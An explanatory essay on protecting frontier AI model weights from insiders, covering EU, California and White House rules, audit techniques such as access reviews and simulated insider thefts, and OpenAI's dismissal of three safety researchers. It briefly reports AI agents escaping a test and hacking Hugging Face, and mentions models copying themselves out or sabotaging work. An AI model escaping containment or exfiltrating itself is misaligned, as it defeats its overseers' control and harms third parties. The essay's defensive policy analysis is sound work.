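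But a law firm bears this burden only towards its own former clients, not towards someone it used to act against, the Court of Appeal has held, according to Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*. Most people whom stolen weights could harm have never been the AI company's clients, so a legislature would have to give them similar protection. The company also couldn't meet the "no real risk" standard against a foreign intelligence service, since even SL5 is only a plausible defence. A legislature could still require the company to prove that its barrier works, without waiting for someone else to prove a leak.

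### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses insiders most directly. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign the code commit to "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work. A template by METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists three main measures: encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and guarding against insiders. The template exempts models less capable than one already free to download, since a thief would gain little from them.

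ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the EU's Code of Practice, how much protection a company needs depends on the "Security Goal" it specifies. The code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to demand information, access to models and recalls since August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that the Commission can also fine providers.

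California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer", in the words of DLA Piper (2025). An employee who copies the weights without permission has transferred them, so the framework has to cover insiders. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company can therefore obey the law by publishing a weak plan and following it, but may break the law if it publishes an ambitious plan and falls short. Misleading statements can also bring civil liability, according to ZwillGen. Both rules discourage lies, but they also give companies' lawyers a reason to keep plans vague.

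An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law instead requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a theft by a foreign laboratory that quietly runs the copy.

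The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, calls for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards may be set a month after the auditors are hired, an auditor could start work before the company has decided what to check.

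A bigger gap for weight security is that the accord's four commitments don't mention employees or stolen weights. They concern how models behave, such as whether they hack other systems, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore comply with the accord even if its auditor never checked who can copy the weights.

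| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign; other makers of the most capable models must satisfy the AI Act another way | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, by promise only |
| What the company discloses | A description of all its security measures, to the EU's AI Office | A public framework, with trade secrets removed | A roadmap for technical controls, by December 31, 2026 |
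| Who may inspect | The European Commission | No routine inspector; the state attorney general enforces the law | An auditor the company hires |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The EU's rules come closest to the standard KPMG faced, because the European Commission can ask for evidence before anything has leaked. But a company can satisfy all three sets of rules on paper without anyone testing its barriers by trying to steal model weights or training data.

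### What an audit would test

An auditor first needs a complete list of what the company is protecting. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an inventory of all internal models, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. It credits Anthropic with publishing a similar inventory in February 2026, though that one apparently grouped variants under one model's name. If the inventory omits a small research team's copy of the weights, the audit will miss everyone with access to that copy.

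**Comparing access lists with jobs.** Suppose 140 accounts can read the weights of a company's best model. The auditor gets that list from the servers, not from the security team's records, and asks which current task requires each account. She finds that 85 belong to people who need access, 35 to people who have moved to other work, and 20 to automated programs. The company can close the 35 that day. It then has to find out who can edit the 20 programs, because those engineers may be able to read the weights through them. This test measures how many people could steal the weights, but not whether any of them would. It would not have flagged Linwei Ding, whose job at Google entitled him to the files he took.

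**Sampling wall-crossings.** The auditor picks 60 of the past year's approvals at random and checks who gave each one, for what reason, and when the access ended. If 5 percent of all approvals were improper, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

An auditor who samples records of barrier crossings will miss any crossing that nobody recorded. Unrecorded crossings were the SEC's main complaint about banks in 2012. The auditor should therefore also choose people who opened a protected file and look for their approvals. Neither method will detect secrets that researchers share in conversation.

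**Tracing a marker file.** The auditor places a harmless fake document containing a unique phrase among the secrets of one compartment. Over the following weeks, she searches for the phrase in chat systems, contractors' folders and the answers of the company's AI assistants. A hit shows a route that real secrets could take, such as TikTok employees' habit of pasting restricted data into Lark. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody had a reason to share a dull document. The search also misses anyone who passes on the idea in different words.

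A company can test its barriers by having people pose as malicious insiders. A few executives know about the exercise, but the security team doesn't. One tester might join as a researcher with an ordinary account and try to copy a decoy file as large as the weights. Another might ask colleagues for a training recipe, or walk into a meeting room he has no reason to be in. If a tester succeeds, the company has a proven weakness to fix. If all of them fail, the barriers could still be weak. Even if the attempts were independent, a company that catches ten testers out of ten could have a true catch rate as low as 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers might also threaten an employee's family or spend five years earning trust, which testers can't do.

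In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that teams from the US intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure. These teams know more about foreign intelligence services' methods than a commercial auditor does. They would also learn much about how to break into the companies, so their reports would need an information barrier too.

**Checking leavers' accounts.** The auditor takes the names of everyone who left in the past year and checks whether any of their passwords, badges or access keys still work. She can get employees' names from payroll, but for contractors she needs the records of every firm that supplied them, and those may be out of date. The test would find access the company forgot to revoke, but not what a leaver copied beforehand or still remembers.

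No leading AI company appears to have published the results of tests like these on its human insiders. Anthropic has described its controls and admitted that they would not stop a sophisticated insider, which is more than most of its competitors have done. The closest example is a pilot at OpenAI, in which researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An assessment of safety systems also does not show whether the company would notice a disloyal engineer.

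Companies have a good reason to keep detailed results private. Delaney and colleagues warn that malicious insiders can use an account of insider defences as a guide, and recommend sending it to regulators in a confidential annex. The annex would include the number of people at each level of access, records of security violations and vetting methods. Without helping a thief much, a company could still tell the public who tested its defences, when, how many serious weaknesses they found and how many remain unfixed after 90 days.

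### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's and talk directly to its staff. Their announced tasks are testing models and safeguards, and don't include looking for spies.

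Anthropic currently pays Accenture for this work but wants government or pooled funding to replace its payments eventually. An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR is discussing a similar pilot that it would fund itself, which would remove that problem.

Giving evaluators an employee's access also creates a risk, because it makes them insiders under CISA's definition, and a foreign state could recruit them as it could recruit an engineer. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Anthropic has therefore told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. That rule is easy to follow, but some safety problems come from the architecture, and evaluators have to judge those problems without seeing it.

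### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI's disagreement with three of its researchers began in a similar way. In July 2026, some of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the evaluators at METR investigate and made Tomek Korbak their main technical contact. METR hired an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to help examine the logs.

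Meanwhile Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were warning inside OpenAI about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used such a technique. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

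OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the researchers it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on October 9, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed in a public letter. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it encouraged debate about safety, and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

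The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no specifics and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says the company dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

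Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it believes the three mishandled. The accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak's job could have required him to talk to METR while company policy forbade him to use Signal for it. OpenAI had good reason to worry about its architectures, because a single message can leak algorithmic insights like these. Disappearing messages also erase the record that would show whether anyone leaked them. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages basic security practice, and the feature does protect a conversation if someone steals the phone.

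OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access itself. If Wang is right that she had asked for it to be removed, the company left an unnecessary permission open for months, and a simple comparison of access lists with employees' jobs would have revealed it.

The dismissals may make future audits less useful even if OpenAI was justified. Wang fears that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An evaluator can read logs without anyone's help, but usually learns about informal exceptions from the people who make them.

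### Where employees can legally report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107, that protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell these employees about their rights.

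Suppose a safety researcher discovers that 200 people can copy the weights, although the company promised a limit of 50 in its published framework. She can report this to the attorney general because the company may be breaking the act. These rules don't protect her if she sends the same evidence to METR without permission, since a private evaluator is not on the list. They may not protect an engineer who spots the problem but has no role in managing risk, and who might then have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

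Federal trade-secret law makes a similar distinction. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That would cover the researcher's visit to a lawyer, but not a Signal chat with an outside expert about a worrying but legal design. None of the White House accord's four commitments protects employees who speak to the auditors the accord calls for.

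A company can close much of this gap with a written rule. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for one in a letter, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The rule could list the evaluators and the subjects that need extra approval, and set up a channel that keeps a copy of every message where the employee's managers can't read it. If an evaluator needs to see an architecture, the company could use a wall-crossing, in which one vetted evaluator studies the design on the premises and takes nothing away. The saved messages would protect an honest employee against a false accusation and make it harder for a spy to pass off a leak as a conversation with an auditor.
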